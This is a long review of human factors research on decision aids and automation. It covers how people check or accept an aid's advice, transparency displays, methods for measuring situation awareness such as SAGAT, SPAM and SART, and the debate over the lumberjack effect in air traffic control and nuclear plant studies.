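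*Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* reports decision times for right and wrong advice, although the advice came from computer-generated human faces instead of a decision aid. On hard trials, people took about as long with correct advice (1.46 seconds) as with wrong advice (1.45 seconds). When the advice was correct, they decided about 0.26 seconds faster if they agreed with it than if they disagreed, but when it was wrong, they were about 0.1 seconds faster if they disagreed. If people had been accepting advice without looking, agreement should have been faster in both cases. They seem to have been weighing their own evidence, which usually favoured the right answer.

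### Faster judgement or less checking

An aid can save time by making the judgement easier or by leading people to skip it, and the average time doesn't show which happened. Suppose a decision takes 10 seconds without help, and an aid is right 80 per cent of the time. One person uses the aid to organise the evidence, checks every case and takes 6 seconds. Another checks half the cases in the usual 10 seconds and accepts the advice in the other half after 2. Both average 6 seconds. If checking always catches errors, the first person makes no mistakes, while the second accepts half of the wrong advice and gets 10 per cent of all decisions wrong.

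To tell whether people check an aid's advice, researchers need response times and accuracy for wrong advice alone. People who check should take longer when the evidence conflicts with the advice and should often reject it, while those who don't should accept wrong advice as quickly as right advice. Records of where people looked or which data they opened would strengthen the test, because people who are unsure can also decide slowly without checking.

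When a task includes writing a report, an aid can also save time by drafting it. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists took about 5.5 minutes to read and report an abnormal chest X-ray by hand, and about 2.5 minutes when the AI supplied its reasoning and a draft report. When it supplied only a label, such as "collapsed lung", the saving was negligible because they still had to find and describe the abnormality. The radiologists still confirmed every finding when they had the draft, so much of the 3 minutes saved was probably writing time.

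*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports a similar time saving for CT scans, from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes, with a draft that readers could copy and edit. The radiologists attributed the lack of missed findings to their own careful first review of each case. That review protects them, but it also limits how much reading time the AI can save. Starting with the draft and checking it against the scan might save more time, but it would be dangerous because they would lose the protection of that first review. Neither study gives separate times for cases in which the draft was wrong.

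### Showing the aid's reasoning

If people follow wrong advice because they can't see how the aid reached it, an aid that shows its reasoning should help them catch errors. Researchers call this transparency. A transparent route planner might show the threat it is avoiding, how it weighed that threat, and what it expects to happen on the new route.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with a simulated military convoy. In each, 60 participants supervised three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions. A software agent proposed 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from their commander's messages, for example news that a danger on the original route had cleared.

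One group saw only the proposed change. Another also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours old the report was. In the second experiment, the map also showed dangers on the alternative route, and the agent's explanations covered both routes and how it had weighed each danger.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
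| **First experiment:** wrong advice accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Time to accept wrong advice | 8.0 s | 6.1 s | 7.9 s |
| Time to reject wrong advice | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| **Second experiment:** wrong advice accepted | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Time to accept wrong advice | 12.2 s | 14.4 s | 12.4 s |
| Time to reject wrong advice | 10.8 s | 11.3 s | 12.5 s |

In the first experiment, giving a short reason for the advice cut the acceptance of wrong advice by almost two thirds, but adding the age of the report removed most of that benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous because participants had no rule for how old was too old, so they deferred to the agent. The short reason may have worked because participants could compare it directly with information they already had. For example, if the agent cited a roadside bomb and the commander had reported the area clear, the advice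 was plainly out of date.

The second experiment found no significant effect of showing the agent's reasoning. Participants accepted little wrong advice even without a reason, probably because they could see the dangers on both routes. The two experiments used different people, so the comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that better information about the world can help people reject wrong advice more than an explanation of the advice does. Even with this information, participants did not do well overall. They made about 13.3 correct decisions out of 18, and would have made 12 by accepting every proposal.

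Wright and colleagues treated short decision times as a possible sign of complacency, but the results don't show a simple link between speed and complacency. People who accepted wrong advice without seeing a reason for it took slightly longer than people who rejected it. Many of those who accepted it were therefore probably uncertain rather than inattentive. The simulation also paused once participants had acknowledged a proposal, which removed the time pressure that might make someone on a real convoy skip checking the advice.

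Trust was a poor guide to performance. In the first experiment, the group that rejected most wrong advice gave the agent the lowest ratings for trust and usability. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a robot vehicle. Trust rose only in the group that saw the vehicle's status and reasoning, not in the group that also saw its projections and their uncertainty, but the students' understanding of the situation did not differ between groups.

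Later studies of choosing uninhabited vehicles found more benefit from transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment with 131 students, found that showing more of the aid's reasoning helped them accept right advice and reject wrong advice, while showing its confidence did not. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that greater transparency led to faster but not more accurate decisions with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. When the team pooled its experiments with this task, transparency improved both speed and accuracy.

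In these experiments, people decided faster with the additional display, even though it gave them more to read. The display showed calculated scores as bars, so it did arithmetic that participants would otherwise have done themselves. This can reduce the work of judgement. But when the aid overlooked a storm on the route, for example, the bars would also be wrong, and a person who compared only the bars would save time but miss the error.

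Explanations in ordinary language have the same weakness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations from a large language model. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, but much of the increase came on trials where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also led to the slowest responses, even though timing began only after the full explanation had appeared. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied teaching decisions by experienced tutors and online participants. Wrong AI suggestions led both groups into errors, whether the suggestions came as labels, written reasons or highlighted text. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only labels, tutors made errors on 66 per cent of questions and online participants on about 76 per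 cent.

Another proposal is to give advice only when people ask for it, so that they think about the problem first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with AI advice that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. When advice was optional, people asked for it on 27 per cent of pairs and then tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. On the other pairs, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but made more of their own. Overall accuracy was the same as when the advice was always shown. Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose how much of the aid's reasoning to see. Participants chose the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, and used the advice no more accurately than people do when they have no choice.

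## What situation awareness is and how it is measured

Situation awareness is what a person using an aid knows about the situation. Response times and error rates don't measure this knowledge, which matters most when the aid fails and the person has to carry on alone. The engineer Mica Endsley set out the most widely used account in two chapters of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994). She defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future.

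### Three levels of awareness

Endsley treats perception, comprehension and projection as levels, each building on the one below. For the controller with two converging aircraft, perception means reading that one is flying east, level at 33,000 feet, and the other is flying north, climbing past 29,000 feet. Comprehension means understanding that their paths cross and that the northbound aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. Projection means expecting them to be too close in about five minutes.

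Awareness can fail at any level. A controller may never read the climbing aircraft's altitude, or may read both altitudes without putting them together. Projection can go wrong even when the lower levels are right. Suppose the northbound aircraft is climbing at 800 feet a minute and will reach 33,000 feet in five minutes, just as the paths cross. A controller who assumes it is climbing at 1,200 feet a minute expects it to be at 35,000 feet by then, safely above the other aircraft, and so does not intervene.

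Situation awareness includes only what is relevant to the person's goals. For an air traffic controller, an aircraft's destination may not matter, but a storm outside the sector matters once pilots ask to fly around it. Researchers therefore have to identify the relevant elements separately for each job.

### What situation awareness is not

Attention is a means of gaining awareness, but a person can have either without the other. A controller who is listening to a pilot can look straight at an altitude without registering it, while one who read the altitude 20 seconds ago still knows it after looking away.

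Workload is also separate from situation awareness, although too much of it tends to reduce awareness. A controller with only two aircraft on a quiet night may have stopped watching them. During a rush, another controller may know where every aircraft is but have no capacity left for anything else.

Endsley also separates awareness from lasting knowledge of how a system behaves, which she calls a mental model. An experienced air traffic controller starting a shift knows the rules, the routes and how fast each type of aircraft climbs, but doesn't know where any aircraft is until a colleague describes the current traffic.

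Situation awareness is distinct from performance, though the two are easily confused. A controller may fully understand a conflict with 15 seconds left but be unable to speak because another pilot is using the frequency. Another controller may miss the conflict but happen to prevent it by stopping an aircraft's climb for some other reason. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) say that better awareness makes good decisions more likely but does not guarantee them.

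Some experimenters have tried to measure situation awareness more directly by secretly changing or removing something on the display and timing the reaction. Endsley considers this misleading because a slow reaction can be mistaken for a failure to notice the change. For example, a controller who sees an aircraft vanish from the radar may assume that its equipment has failed and wait a few sweeps for it to come back.

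### Freezing the task and asking questions

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) compares what people believe with what is true. It works like this:

1. Researchers interview experts to find out what goals the operator has, which decisions those goals require, and what the operator must perceive, understand and predict to make them.
2. They turn these requirements into a large set of questions.
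3. Participants do the job in a simulator, which stops at a random moment. The displays go blank.
4. Participants answer a selection of the questions. A controller might have to give an aircraft's altitude, say whether it is following its instructions, and name any pair that will come too close.
5. Researchers score the answers against the simulator's own records.

SAGAT can show which facts a person knows and at which level their awareness fails. Its questions cover almost everything relevant, so participants can't prepare by watching one item. They can also reveal when a display improves one kind of knowledge at the expense of another. In an earlier experiment, Endsley found that a three-dimensional display improved pilots' awareness of other aircraft's altitude but reduced their awareness of distance and direction.

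The main complaints about SAGAT are that freezing the simulation disrupts the task and that the answers depend too heavily on working memory. Endsley reports two studies in which the freezes did not change how people behaved and memory limits did not distort the answers. But because the screen is blank during the questions, researchers can't tell whether someone who forgot an altitude could have found it in a second. SAGAT also requires a simulation or other task that researchers can safely stop, which rules out most real operations.

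### Asking questions while the task continues

Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which operators answer questions while the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The operator first gets a prompt that a question is waiting and accepts it when there is time. The question then appears. Researchers record how long the operator takes to accept, how long the operator then takes to answer, and whether the answer is right. They use the time to accept as a measure of workload and the time to answer as a measure of awareness, reasoning that people answer quickly if they remember the information or know where to look for it.

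In *Conflict Resolution Automation and Pilot Situation Awareness*, Dao, Brandt and colleagues used this method with airline pilots on simulated flights of about 80 minutes. Every three minutes, pilots were prompted to accept a question, such as how many aircraft would come within 10 nautical miles and 2,000 feet in the next five minutes. The seven pilots in the analysis took an average of 4.7 seconds to accept a question and 15.4 seconds to answer it, and 81 per cent of their answers were right. Right answers took an average of 14.9 seconds and wrong ones 18.1, which supports the idea that quick answers reflect better awareness.

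However, answer time reflects more than awareness. It includes the time taken to read the question, recall or find the answer, and do any work in between. Suppose one controller remembers an altitude and gives it after 4 seconds. Another has to look it up and takes 7 seconds. A third remembers it too, but deals with a pilot's call first and takes 10 seconds. If we judged by time alone, the third controller would seem the least aware, despite having remembered the altitude.

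The prompt is meant to prevent this by letting people wait for a quiet moment, but work can pick up again after they accept. People also divide their time between the task and the question differently, which is why Endsley rejects answer time as an indicator. The pilots' results do not rule out her objection. They answered most slowly when automation resolved most of the conflicts (16.8 seconds, against 13.7 in the fastest condition), and they were also slowest to accept the prompt in that condition (5.5 seconds against 4.3). The difference in acceptance time was not significant, but a study of seven pilots could easily miss a real difference in workload.

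Asking questions only in quiet moments provides little information about awareness at the busiest times. In the pilots' experiment, prompts expired after a minute, and between 4 and 8 per cent went unanswered, depending on the condition. A question can also remind people to check something they had neglected.

### Asking people to rate their own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) came out of interviews in which Royal Air Force aircrew described what went with good and poor awareness. In its shortest version, people rate three things after a task: the demand on their attention (*D*), the attention they had available (*S*) and their understanding of the situation (*U*). Its developers proposed combining these as

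awareness = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 7. A controller on a quiet shift rates understanding at 5, demand at 2 and supply at 5, for a score of 5 − (2 − 5) = 8. In a rush, the controller understands the traffic just as well and has as much attention to give, but demand rises to 6 and the score drops to 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. Critics have a strong case that SART largely measures workload.

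A more basic problem with self-ratings is that people can't report a conflict they have never noticed, though they may realise that they are lost. Endsley suspects that such ratings mostly measure confidence. Ratings made afterwards also depend on the outcome. In a re-analysis of a fighter missile trial, pilots' ratings of their own awareness correlated highly with their performance. Green and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which SART predicted mission performance only weakly and another in which it did not predict how well people answered objective questions.

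SART is cheap and doesn't interrupt the task, so testers can use it in real operations. It may be most useful alongside SAGAT, because using both can help testers identify people who are confident but wrong, who are more dangerous than people who know their picture is incomplete. The sonar operators, for example, grew more confident in their false alarms after a night without sleep.

### Inferring awareness from the eyes, brain and body

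An eye tracker records where a person looks and when. Endsley objected in 1994 that it can't show whether the person took in what they looked at, and that it misses what they notice in their peripheral vision. Brain recordings can show that something registered, but not whether the person understood it correctly or still remembers it. These signals are still attractive because they are continuous and don't require the operator to do anything. Software could in principle use them to detect when an operator is losing track of the situation, then add an alert or hand back some of the work.

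In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tested how far six kinds of sensor could replace questions as a measure of situation awareness. Their 31 participants did a simulated flying task for 24 minutes. They watched dials and warning lights, took over steering when an autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies on request and kept fuel tanks at the right level. The task froze 12 times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. A question might be whether a pump was on (perception), whether a tank was filling (comprehension) or whether the tank would be outside its limits in 30 seconds (projection).

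The sensors recorded eye movements, the brain's electrical activity (EEG), blood oxygen at the front of the brain, heartbeat, breathing and the skin's electrical conductance. The team fitted models to 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict awareness scores in the other 20 per cent. In the table, 0 means a model did no better than predicting the average score every time, and 1 would mean its predictions were perfect.

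| | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | All levels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Six single-sensor models, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye-tracking models, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The signals carried some information, since none of the 50 sets of models that the team trained on shuffled scores did as well. But the predictions were rough, and for all levels together the six combined models were off by an average of 0.60 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, always predicting the average would be off by about 0.80, so the sensors removed about a quarter of the error. Smith and colleagues say this may not be good enough to guide a system in real time.

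The scores were hard for the models to predict partly because guessing alone could produce a high one. Participants averaged 4.87 right answers out of 6, but someone who guessed every answer would get five or six right on about one attempt in nine. The team therefore averaged each score with those from the freezes before and after it.

Each participant's data appeared in both the training and the test sets, and because of that averaging, neighbouring scores shared some of the same answers. The models may partly have learned which people usually scored well, rather than when a person's awareness rose or fell. Shuffling the scores among trials would also destroy that pattern, so the comparison with shuffled scores doesn't rule this out, but a test on new participants would. The best figure, 0.48, probably also overstates the models' accuracy, because the team chose EEG and eye tracking after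 seeing how each sensor performed on the same data.

### Does losing awareness explain an error?

Dekker and Hollnagel, in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), argue that human factors research is prone to "folk models", which replace one label with another, can't be proved wrong, and spread to situations they were never meant for. Their main example was complacency. Sidney Dekker presses the charge against situation awareness in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

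1. A cause must be something that one can identify separately from its effect.
2. Investigators conclude that operators lost awareness because the operators missed something that turned out to matter.
3. The lost awareness is therefore the same fact as the error, under another name.
4. Saying that operators erred because they lost awareness explains nothing.

Dekker adds that hindsight leads investigators almost automatically to find a loss of situation awareness, because anyone who knows how an accident ended can always find some fact the operator was unaware of. By his account, 85 per cent of the reports Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to such a loss. He also describes a prosecution that treated an operator's "lost" awareness as criminal negligence in an accident that killed two people. He worries that a term researchers meant to be neutral now helps to convict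 the people the field set out to protect.

Endsley's method, SAGAT, directly counters the second premise. It measures awareness at random moments, before anyone knows how the task will end, and compares it with records instead of with the outcome. The concept can be tested because the scores could fail to predict performance. Green and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which SAGAT and SPAM both predicted performance to similar extents.

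One of those analyses, Endsley's review, is again circular. It counted only positive, statistically significant correlations between awareness and performance, on the grounds that not every measure of awareness is relevant to performance. If a question counts as relevant only when it predicts performance, no result can count against the concept. An analysis without this filter found smaller effects. Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding which questions are relevant before they see the results, which is the purpose of the expert interviews in SAGAT.

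Dekker's objection therefore holds for many accident reports but not for a well-run experiment. An investigator who writes that a controller "lost situation awareness" still has to say which fact the controller missed, whether the display showed it, and what the controller was doing instead.

### Can a whole system be aware?

Neville Stanton and colleagues draw a different lesson from accidents, which is that situation awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools. They observe that nobody in air traffic control has all the information. The pilot knows what the aircraft is about to do, the controller knows the traffic around it, and the software holds the flight plans, but none of them needs all of it. Keeping aircraft apart depends on the right information reaching the right place in time, and therefore on how the people and tools are connected.

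*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, uses this view to defend the concept of situation awareness. It argues that Dekker tacitly assumes one approach to the concept, which treats the operator as a component that breaks, and that anyone who starts there will end up doubting the concept altogether. If systems lose awareness, an investigator has no reason to stop at the last person who operated the controls.

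Endsley defines a team's situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. If two people both need a fact, both must know it. For example, a radar system may hold the altitudes of two aircraft, but only the controller can issue the instruction that keeps them apart, so the aircraft could collide if the controller hasn't noticed their altitudes.

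Stanton's side could accept every fact in that example and say the system failed to get information to the person who needed it. The two accounts disagree more about what to study than about what happened. Stanton's wider view is better for finding the causes of an accident because it directs investigators to the display, the staffing and the procedures. It is less useful for predicting what a controller will do in the first ten seconds after the software stops, because that depends on what that one person knows.

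### Is it enough to know where to look?

Durso and colleagues built SPAM on the idea that people needn't remember what they can read off a display. People with a good display remember less of its contents because they can look up each item when they need it, and they may perform just as well as someone who has memorised everything. SAGAT blanks the display, so people score lower when they don't remember information they would normally look up. A low score therefore does not necessarily indicate a problem.

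Endsley replies that working memory is a smaller obstacle than this suggests. Experienced people recognise a situation as one of a familiar kind and draw much of its meaning from long-term memory without effort. A controller who understands the traffic should therefore be able to answer many questions about it with the screen blank.

This dispute matters for aids because many of them are designed so that people don't have to remember things. If a display reliably shows the information, forgetting it often does no harm. A controller who can't recall a call sign can read it from the screen in a second or two, a delay that matters only when time is very short.

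People need a reason to look something up, as well as the time to do it. The controller can safely forget that the northbound aircraft was at 29,000 feet, but not that it is climbing towards another aircraft's level. A controller who has lost track of that has no reason to check either altitude, even though both are easy to find on the screen. Forgetting details therefore does less harm than losing comprehension and projection. An aid can also take over some of the comprehension and projection by warning of the conflict, but the controller's safety margin then depends on how good the warning is.

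Knowing where to look doesn't help if a filter has wrongly removed the information or the display has gone dark. A SAGAT freeze simulates a dark display, so its scores are most relevant to tasks where people may have to work without the display. If the display will almost certainly stay on, answers given with the screen visible are a fairer measure of situation awareness.

Researchers testing an aid could ask the same kinds of questions with the screen dark and with it visible. If the aid lowers scores only when the screen is dark, people are relying on the display for details and will need time to work out the situation again if it fails. If the aid also lowers scores when the screen is visible, people no longer understand what the screen shows.

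## When and why automation lowers situation awareness

A person is out of the loop when they no longer take part in a control task and so are slower or less able to resume it. An air traffic controller is out of the loop if software finds conflicts, chooses solutions and sends the instructions. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divides the problem into detecting that the automation has failed and then working out what state the system is in. An alarm can alert the controller to the failure within a second, but working out the system's state can take much longer because the controller may have to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic one aircraft at a time.

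### How people lose track

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris attribute the problem to a possible loss of skill and of situation awareness. They suggest three ways in which automation could lower awareness:

- People monitor less. They may become complacent because the system is usually right, or their attention may fade during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.
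- People process information passively. A controller who has to solve a conflict compares altitudes, headings and speeds. One who watches the software solve it can read the same numbers without putting them together.
- People get different feedback. A controller who gives instructions by radio hears each pilot read them back. If the software sends the instructions by data link, that check disappears unless the designer replaces it.

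The right remedy depends on which explanation applies. Getting people to look at the screen more often should help if they have stopped monitoring it, but not if they look without thinking or if the screen doesn't show what they need.

Some of the evidence on vigilance comes from cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Vasta and Biondi (2025) reviewed 41 studies of these systems in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior*. In three of the studies, drivers had to respond to a simple signal, such as a light or a vibration, every few seconds. Their responses slowed more over time with the automation than in manual driving. In one of the three, the difference appeared after 40 minutes. But in another study, responses got faster over time, and only with the automation on.

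Slow responses are also hard to interpret here, because either too much work or too little can cause them. A signal every few seconds is a poor model of a failure that happens once a year. These results make a vigilance decrement under automation plausible, but they don't show how many rare failures drivers would miss.

### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris tested the effect of automation using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. When the expert system failed, people who had been using it took longer to make decisions, and these delays coincided with low situation awareness. People lost less situation awareness when they had more control over the decisions.

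Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. This is reasonable because people usually neglect a display when another task draws their attention away, and the participants had no second task. They could still have neglected the display without one.

The experiment doesn't establish that low awareness caused the slow decisions. Automation could have lowered awareness and, separately, slowed decisions, for example because people needed time to switch from approving answers to producing them. To test whether awareness was the cause, an experimenter would have to raise people's awareness without changing the automation and see whether they then recovered faster.

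### Awareness by function in air traffic control

If passive processing is the cause, an aid that only gathers information should do less harm than one that also interprets it or chooses an action. Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, tested this with eight people in a simplified simulation. Each person did two half-hour trials with no aid and two with each of these:

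| Function | What the aid did |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination for 2 seconds as a line swept round the radar display |
| Information analysis | Listed the data on all aircraft in a table and marked those in conflict |
| Decision and action selection | Also recommended how to resolve each conflict |
| Action implementation | Took full control of aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre |

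The aids were adaptive, switching on only when workload seemed high. The software estimated workload from how well the person was watching a separate gauge. The experimenters stopped each trial three times and asked nine questions, three for each level of awareness, about the three aircraft that mattered most at that moment.

People answered perception questions significantly better with the information acquisition aid than with any other aid, and better than with no aid. When all the questions were combined, however, their scores with this aid were significantly better only than their scores with the action implementation aid. Comprehension tended to be higher when people worked manually than when an aid was on, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.062).

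The aid may have improved perception because it showed each aircraft's speed and destination beside the aircraft. The analysis aid listed the same facts in a table and didn't help, so displaying the answers doesn't seem to have been enough. Perhaps people remembered the data less well when they had to match a row in the table to a triangle on the radar display.

The statistics are also less reliable than they look, because the analysis treated the 240 sets of answers almost as if they were independent. They came from only eight people, who each completed ten trials with three stops per trial. The project's report, *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing*, describes two experiments, but each had only eight participants, and only the second was designed to compare the functions in detail.

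*Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (Sethumadhavan, 2009) compared the same four functions with more people. According to Sethumadhavan's thesis, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, 72 participants each controlled traffic with one kind of collision detection aid. When the automation became unreliable, those who had used the information acquisition aid detected an upcoming collision significantly sooner than each of the other three groups.

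Situation awareness appeared to account for the difference. People with the later-stage aids kept track of altitude and destination less well, and people who kept track of them less well took longer to see the collision. The explanation makes sense, since people need to know altitude when two aircraft are converging. As in the navigation experiment, though, Sethumadhavan measured awareness and did not change it directly. Sethumadhavan also compared the aids only with one another, so the results don't show whether an information acquisition aid leaves people more aware than no aid would.

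Some results show that automation can raise situation awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people do a dynamic control task at various levels of automation and found higher awareness when the computer made the decisions. People who don't have to make decisions may have more attention left for monitoring the task.

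### The lumberjack effect

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The group found that people with more automation did better while it worked and worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

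The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. For each experiment, the group ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. Then

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / √(pairs that differ in degree × pairs that differ in result)

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation. People perform best with the highest, and the other two don't differ. Two of the three possible pairs are in the same order when ranked by degree of automation and by performance, and the third is tied on performance, so *τ* = 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. An experiment with no significant differences scores 0.

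The group then averaged the scores across experiments:

| Outcome as degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average *τ* | Rises / no clear change / falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 |

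These averages show how consistently an outcome rises or falls with automation, but not by how much. The synthesis behind the 70 per cent rule for alarms has the same weakness.

The evidence that automation helps while it is working is strong, and the evidence that it harms return-to-manual performance is reasonably good (p = 0.03). The evidence that it lowers situation awareness is much weaker. The test statistic is 1.809, and with 11 experiments even a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires 1.812, so the published p-values of 0.049 and 0.04 are slightly too low. For workload, the published p-value is 0.056, but the test statistic of 1.284 corresponds to about 0.11, so these data give less support than the paper suggests to the claim that more automation lowers workload.

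Results vary widely between experiments. The score for awareness was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment and +0.60 in Endsley and Kaber's. Averaging such results may hide differences between tasks that matter more than the degree of automation.

The meta-analysis also defined situation awareness loosely. It included direct questions and self-ratings, but it also counted errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. Dekker objects to inferring lost awareness from the error itself in accident reports, and his objection also applies to this part of the data.

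### Is there a boundary between analysis and action?

The 2014 meta-analysis proposed that the drawbacks of automation increase most steeply when an aid goes from analysing information to selecting an action. The suggested reason is that people remember what they work out themselves better than what they are given. A controller who has to choose a manoeuvre must understand the conflict well enough to solve it, and still has that understanding if the software stops.

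Six of the 18 experiments compared aids on both sides of this boundary. Their average correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The second figure is much stronger than the overall −0.34, but it comes from only two of the six experiments, with scores of −0.82 and −1, both run by the same three researchers.

The awareness data don't show the boundary. Three of the six experiments measured awareness, and their scores of −0.71, 0 and 0 average −0.24, slightly weaker than the −0.29 for all the experiments. If people cope badly because they no longer choose actions and so understand less, awareness should have fallen more in these three experiments than it did overall.

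Other experiments give the idea mixed support. When Perry and colleagues' aids switched off, people landed more aircraft after using the acquisition or analysis aid than after the decision or action aid. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots tracked and monitored by hand. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves than when the computer released it. This suggests that leaving people a small part of the action can keep them alert, although the experiment measured their responses on a different task from the automated one.

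Sethumadhavan's results place the boundary at an earlier stage of automation. Her analysis aid left the choice of action to the person, yet people who had used it were slower to detect a collision than those who had used the acquisition aid. This fits the idea of passive processing just as well, since people who leave collision detection to an aid don't do the thinking they need when it fails.

It still makes sense to leave some choice of action to a person who may have to take over. But the evidence doesn't justify treating every aid short of a recommendation as safe. The meta-analysis also found no intermediate level of automation that brings the benefits without the drawbacks, although Endsley and Kiris had suggested that such levels might.

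### The dispute over nuclear operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews ran tests on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. A valve failed to close while they worked.

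Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and neither workload nor performance after the failure changed significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections of varying strength.

In the experiment, the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose an aid or receive wrong output from it. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more help from the aid might be better. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how crews perform when the automation fails.

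The experiment measured awareness by having operators judge how important various plant parameters were at a given moment. As Wickens and colleagues point out, someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley's definition of awareness includes the valve's actual state, so the result shows at most that operators knew what to watch. Jamieson and Skraaning reply in their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, that the measure has responded to changes in scenario and worked well in another experiment. That suggests it measures something real, but not that it measures operators' knowledge of the plant's state.

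Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems fit the lumberjack effect, and the differences were clearly significant. People's ratings of their own awareness are poor evidence, for the reasons given earlier, and having difficulty with a procedure isn't the same as failing to recover from a breakdown. Still, the ratings contradict the claim that the experiment gave the model no support of any kind.

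The experiment had only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, so Wickens and colleagues doubt that it could have detected a moderate drop in performance. This is a fair reason to distrust the findings of no difference, but it doesn't explain why awareness rose. The meta-analysis is open to a similar criticism, because it scored small experiments as 0 when they found nothing significant.

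The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between good performance while the automation works and bad performance when it fails. But the model also predicts that awareness falls as automation increases, and researchers can test that prediction separately. The experiment therefore still challenges the model, though it supports a more limited conclusion.

The rise in awareness is also uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides give its test statistic as *F*(3, 63) = 2.68 with p = 0.05, but the usual threshold for significance is about 2.75. The main evidence that automation raises awareness among nuclear operators therefore falls just short of significance, as does the main evidence that it lowers awareness across experiments.

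Jamieson and Skraaning answer all five objections in their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and keep their conclusion. They still caution designers that evidence for the lumberjack model in complex work is lacking. That caution is easier to defend than the claim that the model is wrong for such work. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to real workplaces an open question.

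### What counts as a failure of automation?

The dispute is partly about what "failure" means. Suppose an air traffic controller uses a program that proposes solutions to conflicts. The program might stop working, it might propose a dangerous altitude, or it might work perfectly while one of the aircraft loses an engine. In the meta-analysis, only a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task manually, counted as a test of return-to-manual performance. Wickens and colleagues, in their reply, also include wrong output. The broken valve, like the engine failure, is a fault outside the automation.

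The choice of definition changes which evidence counts. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning list six experiments from complex settings. Three measured return-to-manual performance, and none of these found that it was worse with more automation. The list also includes Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, but has no entry for return-to-manual performance because the displays gave wrong information rather than breaking down. Yet the pilots in that experiment, though professionals in a realistic simulator, did worse with a wrong command than with wrong status information, as the lumberjack effect would lead one to expect.

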